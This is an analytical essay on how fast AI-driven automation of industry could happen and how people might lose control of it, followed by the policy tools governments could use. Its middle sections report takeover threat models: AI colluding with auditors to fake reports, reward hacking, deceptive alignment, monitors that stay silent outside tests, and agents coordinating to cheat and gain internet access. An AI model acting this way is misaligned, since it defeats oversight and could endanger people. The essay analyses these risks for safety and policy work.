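When a robot needs a new motor, a person or another robot has to fit it. If each robot ran for a week and then needed eight hours of work from another robot, repairs would take up about 5% of the robots' time, which is manageable. If only people could do the repairs, the number of technicians would limit how many robots could be kept running.

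### The last 1% of the work

Lee argues that a humanoid is a poor choice for most factory tasks. A simpler robot bolted to the floor costs less, lasts longer and can do 90% of the job as long as somebody sets a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job this way and hire a person for the rest.

Those remaining tasks are spread all over the world. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and others have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could keep a large population of AI systems going. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed today, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

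This is a good argument against early self-sufficiency, because even one essential task that only people can do rules it out. It is a weaker argument against fast growth. If a site needs ten workers where it once needed a thousand, the same workforce can run a hundred times as many sites, as long as people are willing to live near them. Companies can also design new sites around what robots can do. Lee mentions that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

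Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people were still essential. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stalled, or if machines did not take over more of the work of making chips and supplying power. Production of humanoids is rising steeply, but mostly for research and marketing, so it does not yet show that Lee is wrong.

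### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned on the job and never written down.

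Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this work while the experts are still doing it. She also argues that AI that learns quickly could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

The first reply is persuasive where automation would make a lot of money. In Lee's thought experiment all the experts vanish at once, whereas Cotra expects AI to learn the work alongside them over several years. Lee doubted that automating a chip plant would be hugely profitable, because the machines would not necessarily run much faster without people. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot keep up with demand for AI chips. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suggested that the real obstacle might be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America.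 If so, companies have even more reason to pay for a way to record that expertise.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. A firm that makes one valve for one pump may never find it worthwhile to record how its workers make it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such cases, much as AI models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. This is plausible, but it assumes that a robot that has learned many physical tasks will learn the next one easily.

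*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this process economically. Doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, so workers gradually train their own replacements. Data from one task can also help with similar ones. In the model, industries with plenty of data can automate quickly while the rest of the economy still relies on people.

If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls more and more slowly, following a power law. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and reached 10% after 10 years, it would reach 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. People keep these last tasks, even where machines are able to do them, because people do them more cheaply. But when Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive, even if the tasks depend heavily on one another. Their model therefore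 produces both the long tail of human work that Lee expects and the eventual explosion that Cotra expects, but it doesn't estimate how many years either would take.

Cotra's second reply is trial and error, which works best when mistakes are quick and do little damage. A program that fails can run again within seconds, but a mistake at a steelworks can damage a furnace and stop production. Trying different settings at a thousand similar plants at once and sharing the results would speed up learning considerably, but this wouldn't be possible for a plant with unique equipment.

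### Output held back by the slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti have a formula for how far weak links limit output. If a car needs an engine and brakes, ten times as many engines do not give you ten times as many cars. In a version of their model with n equally important tasks, total output Y is

Y = [(1/n) × Σ y<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, as a car needs an engine and brakes. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if one task is done in unlimited amounts.

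Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital can replace labour. Most of the estimates they cite lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model these are upper limits on σ. They also point out that the share of income businesses pay for computers has fallen from 4.3% in 2000 to about 3.0% now, although computing power has grown enormously. This is what one would expect if computers cannot easily replace the other things that production needs.

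Suppose production consists of twenty tasks and people do one unit of each, so that output is 1. Machines then take over nineteen of them at no cost, while the amount of the last task stays the same. With σ at 0.3:

- if the machines do twice as much of each task, output rises to 1.85;
- if they do ten times as much, output rises to 3.5;
- if they do an unlimited amount, output rises to 3.6.

The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the nineteen automated tasks approach zero as their amounts grow. Only the last task's term remains in the sum, so output cannot exceed 20<sup>3/7</sup>, or about 3.6, times its original level, even with 95% of the work automated without limit. Using the same method, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by only 18%.

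### If workers move to the remaining tasks

These figures assume that nobody moves to the remaining task, whereas in Binder's one-in-twenty example the displaced workers move to it. The table shows the factor by which output would rise once machines could do nineteen of the twenty tasks in unlimited quantity.

| Who does the last task | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people who did it before | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
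| A tenth of the displaced workers join them | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| All the displaced workers join them | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Binder's claim that production could grow twentyfold assumes fixed proportions, the least favourable case for him. Jones and Tonetti would accept the arithmetic, since workers in their full model also concentrate on the tasks that machines have not taken over. The outcome depends on how many people can move to those tasks. Almost anyone can learn to carry boxes of parts to a robot, but it takes years to learn to maintain the machines in a chip plant, and few displaced workers live near any given mine in Chile.

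Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, or about four years if industry doubles annually. Binder thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. This guess is the weakest part of his reply, because the remaining tasks would be the ones that had proved hardest to automate.

His point that industry can expand without doctors or babysitters is a better reply to the economists. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Making steel requires none of these, but their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, which is much closer to the work a build-out would require.

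Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show how the two kinds of work come apart. If machines can make more machines without human labour, the stock of machinery grows at the rate

g = sA − d

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and d is the share of machinery that wears out. Consumer goods and services do not appear in the equation, so they can lag far behind without slowing it down. An economy like this might have plenty of steel and very expensive childcare.

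A weak link therefore slows the build-out only if it is in mining, manufacturing, construction, energy or transport. This rules out many of the economists' examples, but not Lee's, which are mostly about work in these sectors.

### How long a delay?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate economic growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If AI keeps machines improving at the same rate as in American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

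Even the faster scenario takes decades, but both scenarios extrapolate from past rates of automation, so neither will convince someone who expects AI to automate physical work much faster than companies ever have. The past rates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated them by asking an AI model which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if automation actually happened at half the pace indicated by the model's answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

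The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) treats physical work separately, because tasks people find easy, such as walking and picking things up, are often very hard for machines. In his example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows at about 22% a year, AI could do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

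These dates depend heavily on the inputs. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but his example uses 10<sup>22</sup> per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so using the per-second figure would shorten the wait for physical automation from 92 years to about six. But his example has only half a million full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would add 35 years. The calculation can illustrate why physical work might be automated later, but it can't reliably predict when. It also leaves out every obstacle except computing power, while most of Lee's concerns are about parts, repairs and cost.

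A common reply to all of these models is that the obstacles they describe would delay rapid growth, not prevent it. Trammell and Korinek argue that if it is possible at any price to build machines that do all human work, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This is a good argument against the claim that rapid growth can never happen, but it gives little indication of when it would. If a robot cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced, and its price stayed the same while wages rose by 2% a year, it would take about 115 years to become worth buying. In practice, falling robot prices would have to close most of the gap.

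Binder similarly argues that the few years a new technology takes to spread hardly matter next to the two decades of uncertainty about when AI will be able to do human work. He is right if the delay is only a few years, but Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years just to get from a good prototype to enough robots, which could be as long as those two decades.

### Slow organisations

Even if robots were cheap and reliable, companies would still have to buy them and reorganise work around them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the process into steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, organisations decide to use them, and the products then spread through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit, so better AI models speed up only part of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor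 expect the largest economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They add that people too often stop at this point, when they should next ask whether trials could be made faster without losing their purpose. On this view, people can work on bottlenecks, so future delays need not match past ones.

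The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) offers some evidence that organisations and institutions matter. When people move from poor countries to the United States, the gap between their wages and those of Americans immediately shrinks by at least 40%. Their skills have not changed, so most of the immediate gain must come from the firms, technology and laws around them. A robot would presumably also produce less in a badly run factory than in a good one.

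The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, because it shows how quickly a well-run economy can put new workers to use. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labour than like cars or trains, which needed new roads and tracks. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, but that comparison is a weak guide to robots. Anyone with a phone could try a chatbot on the day it came out, while a factory has to wait for its robots, install them and change its layout.

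New companies could avoid some of the delay by building automated sites from scratch. If automated plants began as 1% of industry and doubled every year, they would match the rest in less than seven years, even if no existing firm changed how it worked. But the new companies would still have to get their land, power connections and early supplies from existing organisations.

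## The case that people could lose control of automated industry

If Lee is right about the pace, people have decades to decide how much of industry to hand over to machines. Some AI safety researchers think the handover could be dangerous even if it is slow, because an industry that doesn't need people to run it can keep running against their wishes. They differ on how people would lose control. People might stop understanding what the factories do, competition might push companies into decisions that none of them wants, or AI systems might deliberately use the machinery they run against people.

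### Why needing workers is a safeguard

AI runs on chips in data centres, and people make the chips, repair the cooling systems and keep the power stations going. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that while AI depends on this work, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) could not kill everyone without destroying itself too. That would no longer hold once AI could do the work itself, which is why she finds self-sufficiency a more useful milestone than AGI.

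Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker where Binder works, calls self-sufficiency a prerequisite for any lasting AI takeover. Cotra's claim is weaker. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still needing people for important physical tasks. The systems might also trick or force people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. Many rulers have oppressed the people whose work they depended on, so AI's dependence on human workers protects people's lives better than their freedom.

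An AI's need for human workers may not even protect most people's lives. Fifty million workers, a number consistent with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, are about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers depend on farmers, doctors and many others, so the AI would need more people than that, but it could still harm a great many people without losing anyone it needs.

An AI without robots can also act through people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. Christiano said an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and make it unclear whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Coefficient Giving says some people have already tried to carry out what they believed were an AI system's wishes.

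However, human helpers can change their minds, and Coefficient Giving points out that the most dangerous physical actions need several people to cooperate. Capable robots would remove that need. An AI could probably gain power without robots, but they would make it much easier for the AI to keep that power.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three levels of automation, based on how a sector's output would change without people. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least something by themselves. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

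She applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, by which she means chip plants, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else AI needs to run. The table uses made-up numbers for an industry that makes 100 units of AI hardware a year when people and machines work together.

| Level | Output without people | Output without AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
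| Just past adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

If all workers went on strike, output would fall by roughly as much as if they were removed. In this example, a complete strike would cut the industry's output by 98% just after adequacy and by 65% just after parity, but would not reduce it at supremacy. Workers would therefore lose their bargaining power gradually, and they would still have a lot of it when machines could first manage alone.

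AI production could be adequate without being self-sufficient. If machines working alone made chips more slowly than the old chips failed, the industry would shrink. Adequacy would also be hard to notice because, as Cotra points out, nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. The same is surely true of a chip plant.

She expects AI research to pass all three levels first. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee's doubts about repairs and unwritten know-how apply to this step.

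Once AI production reaches supremacy, Cotra expects people to be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result. She also expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, which would make it trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. But the prediction about militaries does not follow from the definition of supremacy. A country could keep soldiers who added nothing to its fighting strength so that somebody could refuse an order. Its army would be weaker for the same money, which a government that felt threatened might not accept.

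### Factories that nobody understands

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes an industrial boom that starts well. AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites, and designs the robots that work in them. Solar farms and chip plants go up at record speed, and investors make a lot of money. But engineers soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so owners judge the AI by its results, such as whether the products sell.

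AI can fake results. In the story, the AI that runs a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and the owner receives an excellent quarterly report even though the factory has earned no revenue. People sensibly respond by penalising AI systems for results that later turn out to be false, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. These measures work for a long time, but they train AI to avoid anything that people would eventually report as a problem, so it could still cause harm that nobody would report.

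Meanwhile, the factories mostly make components for other factories, often in places where few people live. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and parts they can't make sense of. Tracing a machine along the supply chain doesn't tell them what it is for. Some AI auditors always report that everything is fine, while more sceptical ones always report a danger they can't demonstrate in terms people understand. People can find out whether a factory makes ordinary goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. In the end, AI systems take over or destroy the sensors, and people die or lose all power.

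Binder's calculations support one part of this argument, because industry in the fastest-growing economy he considers mostly serves other industry. Customers notice when a toaster doesn't work, but few people would ever see the bearings that a plant makes for construction robots.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) says that most people already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works, and that this isn't bad in itself. But somebody at Amazon does know today, whereas in the world he describes, hardly anyone would understand the most important industries.

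One reader of the 2021 story asked why some of the AI inspectors wouldn't expose the plot, since people would reward them for it. Christiano replied that people would train AI to explain such dangers. His story therefore requires plans that people can't recognise as bad even after someone points out every catch. He considered this one of its more pessimistic features. He also wrote that the technical problem in the story was harder and the outcome worse than he expected, but that society was more competent.

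The argument that people could lose control also depends on AI constantly redesigning factories. If industry grew by building a thousand copies of one plant, engineers who understood the first would understand the rest, as long as somebody checked that the copies matched. Binder's estimate of annual doubling assumes 2017 production methods, so very fast growth doesn't by itself require factories that people can't understand. Such factories become likely when AI keeps changing the designs, which is also what would make growth accelerate.

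### Competition between automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more worried about the pressure on companies than about any one AI system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that use less of it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another. With the help of manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

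Within a few years, most of the employees have retired on generous terms. The companies trade too quickly for ordinary banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, no one can stop the companies, because their sites are too well defended and supply too many basic needs. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

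Critch tells several versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and the banks either fall behind or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Shutting down one company would likewise achieve little if another took its place.

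When Critch published the story, Christiano objected that competition explains why companies would produce a lot, but not why their owners would stop benefiting. A company that serves its owners can automate and invest as fast as any other and still give them the proceeds. If its AI could see that the owners were heading for disaster, it would warn them. If it kept quiet, it would be misaligned, and the misalignment would be the real cause of the catastrophe.

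At the growth rates Binder calculates, looking after people would be cheap. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.59, while another gives 1% of its output to people and grows at 0.584. After ten years, the second company is about 6% smaller than the first, but the 1% it gives away is worth more than three times its entire initial output.

Critch replied that owners would lose control gradually. A company is slower if its AI has to consult the board, so the board asks for fewer consultations, even though it wishes every company would slow down. Each step leaves the AI slightly less aligned with what the board wants. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy while moving ever further from its wishes is a central example of misalignment.

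Both are partly right, since competition would give companies a reason to rely on AI that they don't fully trust. How much they would lose by consulting people depends on the decision. In Binder's model, construction lags of several months slow growth only moderately, so taking one more month to review each new building would slow growth fairly little. But a board could not feasibly approve every trade. Owners could therefore keep control of what their companies build even if they could no longer follow what the companies buy and sell.

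Critch's fastest version is much harder to believe. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day, so the number of factories would double in less than ten hours. Even Binder's redesigned power supply would need sixteen days to double. But Critch's argument doesn't depend on this speed, and his other versions take years.

### AI that turns its machinery against people

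Christiano's 2023 talk is about AI systems that intend harm, which nobody in the production web needs to do. He imagines that AI already runs factories, data centres and other critical infrastructure. It also does most of the monitoring of other AI, because people are too slow and understand too little. He expects AI to have these roles even in his optimistic futures, where good AI keeps bad AI in check. Catastrophe follows only if all these systems, including the monitors, turn against people at about the same time.

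Christiano gives two reasons why AI systems might try to take power. One is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by corrupting the measurement. For instance, it might create false records to hide its mistakes or, in the most extreme case, take power so that nobody could ever correct the score. The other is deceptive alignment, in which an AI has a different goal from the one its developers intended and behaves well during training so that people will trust it with power later.

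When people catch an AI misbehaving, they can punish it. The AI might then learn to behave or learn not to get caught, and Christiano says it is unclear which is more likely. Many systems trained in the same way could learn the same lesson, so they might all fail together. Christiano expects that if these problems are real, experiments will probably provide clear evidence before a catastrophe.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes incidents outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026 in which groups of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. These incidents show that AI systems can work together against their instructions, but the agents did not have access to mines or factories.

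*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power would be much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. Steckler thinks poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces is a more urgent danger, and that many remedies for it would also reduce the risk of a takeover. His argument is persuasive while people still hold the weapons and run the factories that make them, but it is less reassuring about the period that most worries Cotra, when governments and armies might already depend on AI.

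Christiano thinks the danger will start before that period. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions and nobody, including the American president, can stop them. He called the chance of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

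An industrial explosion could not happen that quickly. In Binder's model, industry takes about five years to double for the first time, even after AI can do human work. Christiano's forecasts therefore imply that AI could take over using human helpers and existing machines, and automate industry afterwards. If he is right, a lack of capable robots would not prove that people are safe.

All of this assumes that powerful AI would want to take over. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people once the systems far outnumbered them, and about how much it matters that most current systems seem fairly nice. That niceness is somewhat reassuring, but people can still retrain current systems or switch them off, so it is weaker evidence of how AI would behave without that constraint.

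### Sites with no staff

Critch's companies are hard to stop partly because their sites are well defended. A government rarely needs force to close an ordinary plant. It can order the operators to switch the plant off, ask the engineers what it makes, or tell the electricity company to disconnect it. A plant with its own power supply, robot guards and no employees would leave the government without any of these options.

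Employees can also act on their own by refusing an order or reporting what they see. If a plan needs fifty employees and each has a one in twenty chance of doing this, the chance that none of them does is about 8%. If the plan needs only two employees, the chance is about 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other. Fear can keep a whole workforce silent, while one person who speaks up may encourage others. In either case, a plant without staff has nobody who could refuse or report.

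The danger is similar whether an AI or a small group of people controls automated industry. A few officials planning a coup would benefit as much as an AI would from an arms factory that needed nobody else's cooperation. Making AI obey its owners would prevent it from pursuing its own goals, but it would increase the risk of a coup, because obedient machines would help carry it out. To replace the protection that employees provide by refusing orders, AI would have to refuse some of its owners' orders too, and people would have to be able to trust its judgement about which ones.

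Robot guards might keep an inspector out of such a plant, but a single site could hardly resist a national army. And if a network of factories still imported its chips, a government could stop the deliveries and wait for the stocks to run out. Defended sites would therefore be much more dangerous once the network could supply nearly everything itself.

A plant may also be hard to close because people need it. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut down the production web without fighting a civil war, partly against the people who depend on it to survive. A company that supplied most of a country's food and electricity would need little physical protection against being shut down. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping other suppliers in business, but they would have to start while the automated company was still small and its low prices seemed purely beneficial.

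### Governments that need neither workers nor soldiers

Workers can restrain the people who run a factory, as citizens can restrain their government. Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them accountable. An automated economy could fund and arm a government without either. He points out that rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and warns that full automation could make "every state a petrostate".

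Automation could make rulers even less dependent on their citizens than oil does. A ruler with oil wells still needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots that replaced them might not refuse. But Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so citizens must have some hold on their governments that doesn't come from being needed as taxpayers.

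Most pensioners no longer work and few could fight, but politicians listen closely to them because they vote. Those votes count only while the people with weapons accept election results. This suggests that automating the army and the police would endanger citizens more than automating steelworks would. A country could automate its industry but keep people in its armed forces, if it was willing to pay for them and could still defend itself against rivals that had automated theirs.

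Binder thinks the bad outcome is avoidable. The machines that build drones could also build houses and hospitals, and he thinks they could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. He expects the main obstacles to be political. Citizens would need to secure their share while governments still depended on them, because they would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

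### Which of these dangers depend on speed

Fast growth matters mainly because it affects whether people can understand the factories. Christiano centred his 2021 story on a transition of about three years, although he guessed the real one could take anywhere from three to thirty. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

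If the number of plants doubled every year, about 94% of those operating when an engineering student graduated would have been built since the student started a four-year degree, compared with 24% if the number doubled every ten years. Slow growth helps only if people use the time to study the plants.

The other dangers could arise at almost any speed. Companies have a reason to consult their directors less often whether industry doubles in one year or in twenty. A government could replace its soldiers over a generation, and a slow change might meet less resistance because each step would seem minor. Deliberate misuse by AI depends more on what the AI can do than on how fast industry grows. If Lee is right, self-sufficiency is decades away, but AI could gain power through human helpers in the meantime.

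| Claim | Does it need fast growth? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will stop needing human workers | No | Some essential jobs still need people after companies have tried hard to automate them |
| People will stop understanding the factories | Largely | Independent teams can reliably work out what an unfamiliar plant does, including functions that testers have hidden |
| Competition will take control away from owners | No | Boards of highly automated companies often overrule the AI, and the companies still do well |
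| AI systems will turn on people together | No | AI monitors keep reporting other AI systems, even when silence would earn them a better score |
| Nobody will be able to stop sites without staff | No | Governments regularly shut down such sites in unannounced drills |
| Governments will stop listening to citizens | No | Voters still remove leaders in countries with automated industries and armed forces |

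Engineers could run some of these tests long before an industrial explosion. They could hide a function in a plant today and see whether another team finds it. The results for AI monitors would be the hardest to trust. Gibbs reports that Christiano said AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already change their behaviour. An AI monitor could therefore report other systems during a test but stay silent about a real problem.

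Records of physical work would be harder to fake. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests asking how misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient, then watching for steps in that direction. A simple start would be to record which repairs in chip plants and power stations still need a person, and how quickly that list shrinks.

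## The case that governments can set the pace

Governments could control automated industry more easily than AI software. Someone can quickly send a copy of an AI model across a border as a file, but a copper mine has to stay where the ore is. Its owner needs land, water, roads and a lot of electricity, and officials already have some control over most of these. Supporters of this view only have to show that states could slow or stop automated industry if they chose to, not that it would grow slowly or be safe.

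### Large, slow and hard to hide

An electric furnace needs very roughly 450 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of scrap steel. A plant that melts a million tonnes a year therefore draws about 50 megawatts on average, about as much as 40,000 American homes use. Its owner could use solar panels instead of the grid, but they would cover about five square kilometres, and satellites can photograph a site of that size long before it produces anything.

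The build-out would also begin slowly. Binder expects that even if AI able to do human work arrived today and investors rushed to pay for robots, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In those years, new plants would still need machine tools, grid connections and building crews from the ordinary economy, so regulators could learn from the first hundred automated plants before there were thousands.

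A plant's owner can't easily move it once it is built, so if regulators discover a problem, they can still change the rules for that plant. By contrast, someone who has downloaded an AI model can keep a copy even if the law later forbids it. But a company that dislikes the new rules can build its next plant in another country.

### What governments could use

Mines, power stations and large factories usually need permits before construction starts. Regulators could refuse a permit unless independent engineers can explain what the plant will do. A company could apply long before it needed the plant, so the review would not have to leave any materials idle. But if industry doubled every year and each review took two years, the plants awaiting approval would outnumber those operating by three to one.

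A permit lets a company build a plant, while a licence lets it keep running one. Licences would matter more than permits for automated industry, because AI might redesign a factory so often that within a year it barely resembled the plant officials had approved. Nuclear regulators can already suspend an operator's licence years after a reactor opens.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives their insurers a reason to inspect plants too. It works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. It also does nothing about harm that nobody can trace to a particular plant.

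Governments could also restrict key components. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and few companies make the best reducers, the precision gears in robots' joints. A state that controlled either supply could limit the number of robots without inspecting robot factories, at least until the automated industry could make the part itself.

Such controls can work quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. If steelworks had depended on those models, many would have stopped, including plants that nobody had concerns about.

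A blast furnace or a power station is harder to stop safely than a robot arm, which needs only an emergency button. Iron can solidify in a furnace that shuts down without warning, and hospitals may depend on the power station. If people had a legal right to stop any machine, each plant would therefore need a safe way to shut down, with controls that its AI can't disable. Operators would also have to test those controls regularly to make sure they work.

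Regulators could restrict the robots themselves. RAND, the policy research organisation, recommends specialised designs, minimum levels of security, and bans on overly dangerous combinations of capabilities. A welding robot that can't walk, for example, would be of limited use to an AI trying to seize a site. But RAND warns that most, if not all, broad restrictions of this kind would harm economic competitiveness. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing policies on industrial robots leave risks that policymakers urgently need to address.

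Taxes could slow growth without forbidding anything. In April 2026, OpenAI published a plan to move taxes from payrolls to capital gains and to pay citizens from a national fund, as Small (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*. The plan is meant to share income, but a similar tax could also reduce reinvestment. Suppose a government took a fifth of the money automated industry would otherwise reinvest, and citizens spent it. Binder's maximum growth rate would fall from 0.59 to 0.47 and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to 18, so industry would still grow extremely fast despite the heavy tax.

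### Laws about AI models

The main American proposals cover AI models and the companies that develop them, not the mines and factories that the models might run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
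- **The MONITOR Act** would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let officials make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them. Officials could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

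*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, describes it as a minimum that states could exceed. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. It would matter less for industry, which in Binder's model takes about five years to double for the first time.

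The "kill switch" bill of July 2026 is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could owe $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That might deter an AI company today, but a fixed fine would become trivial if the economy kept doubling. After five doublings, it would be 1/32 as large relative to output.

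California lawmakers introduced a bill in December 2026 that would slow AI research more directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that, from April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for research on advanced AI and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research. But another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

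Some AI developers are asking for stronger rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments will need to define in law how far AI development can safely go, Newsweek reported.

A company could obey all these rules and still use an approved model to build ten thousand factories. The laws could still affect industry indirectly, because limits on AI capabilities would delay AI that could run a mine unaided. Officials with the right to halt a model could also halt every plant that depended on it, but they might hesitate if the same model also ran the electricity grid.

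### A limit on robots

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes a direct limit on industrial growth. The group, headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They also limit how many robots each country can make.

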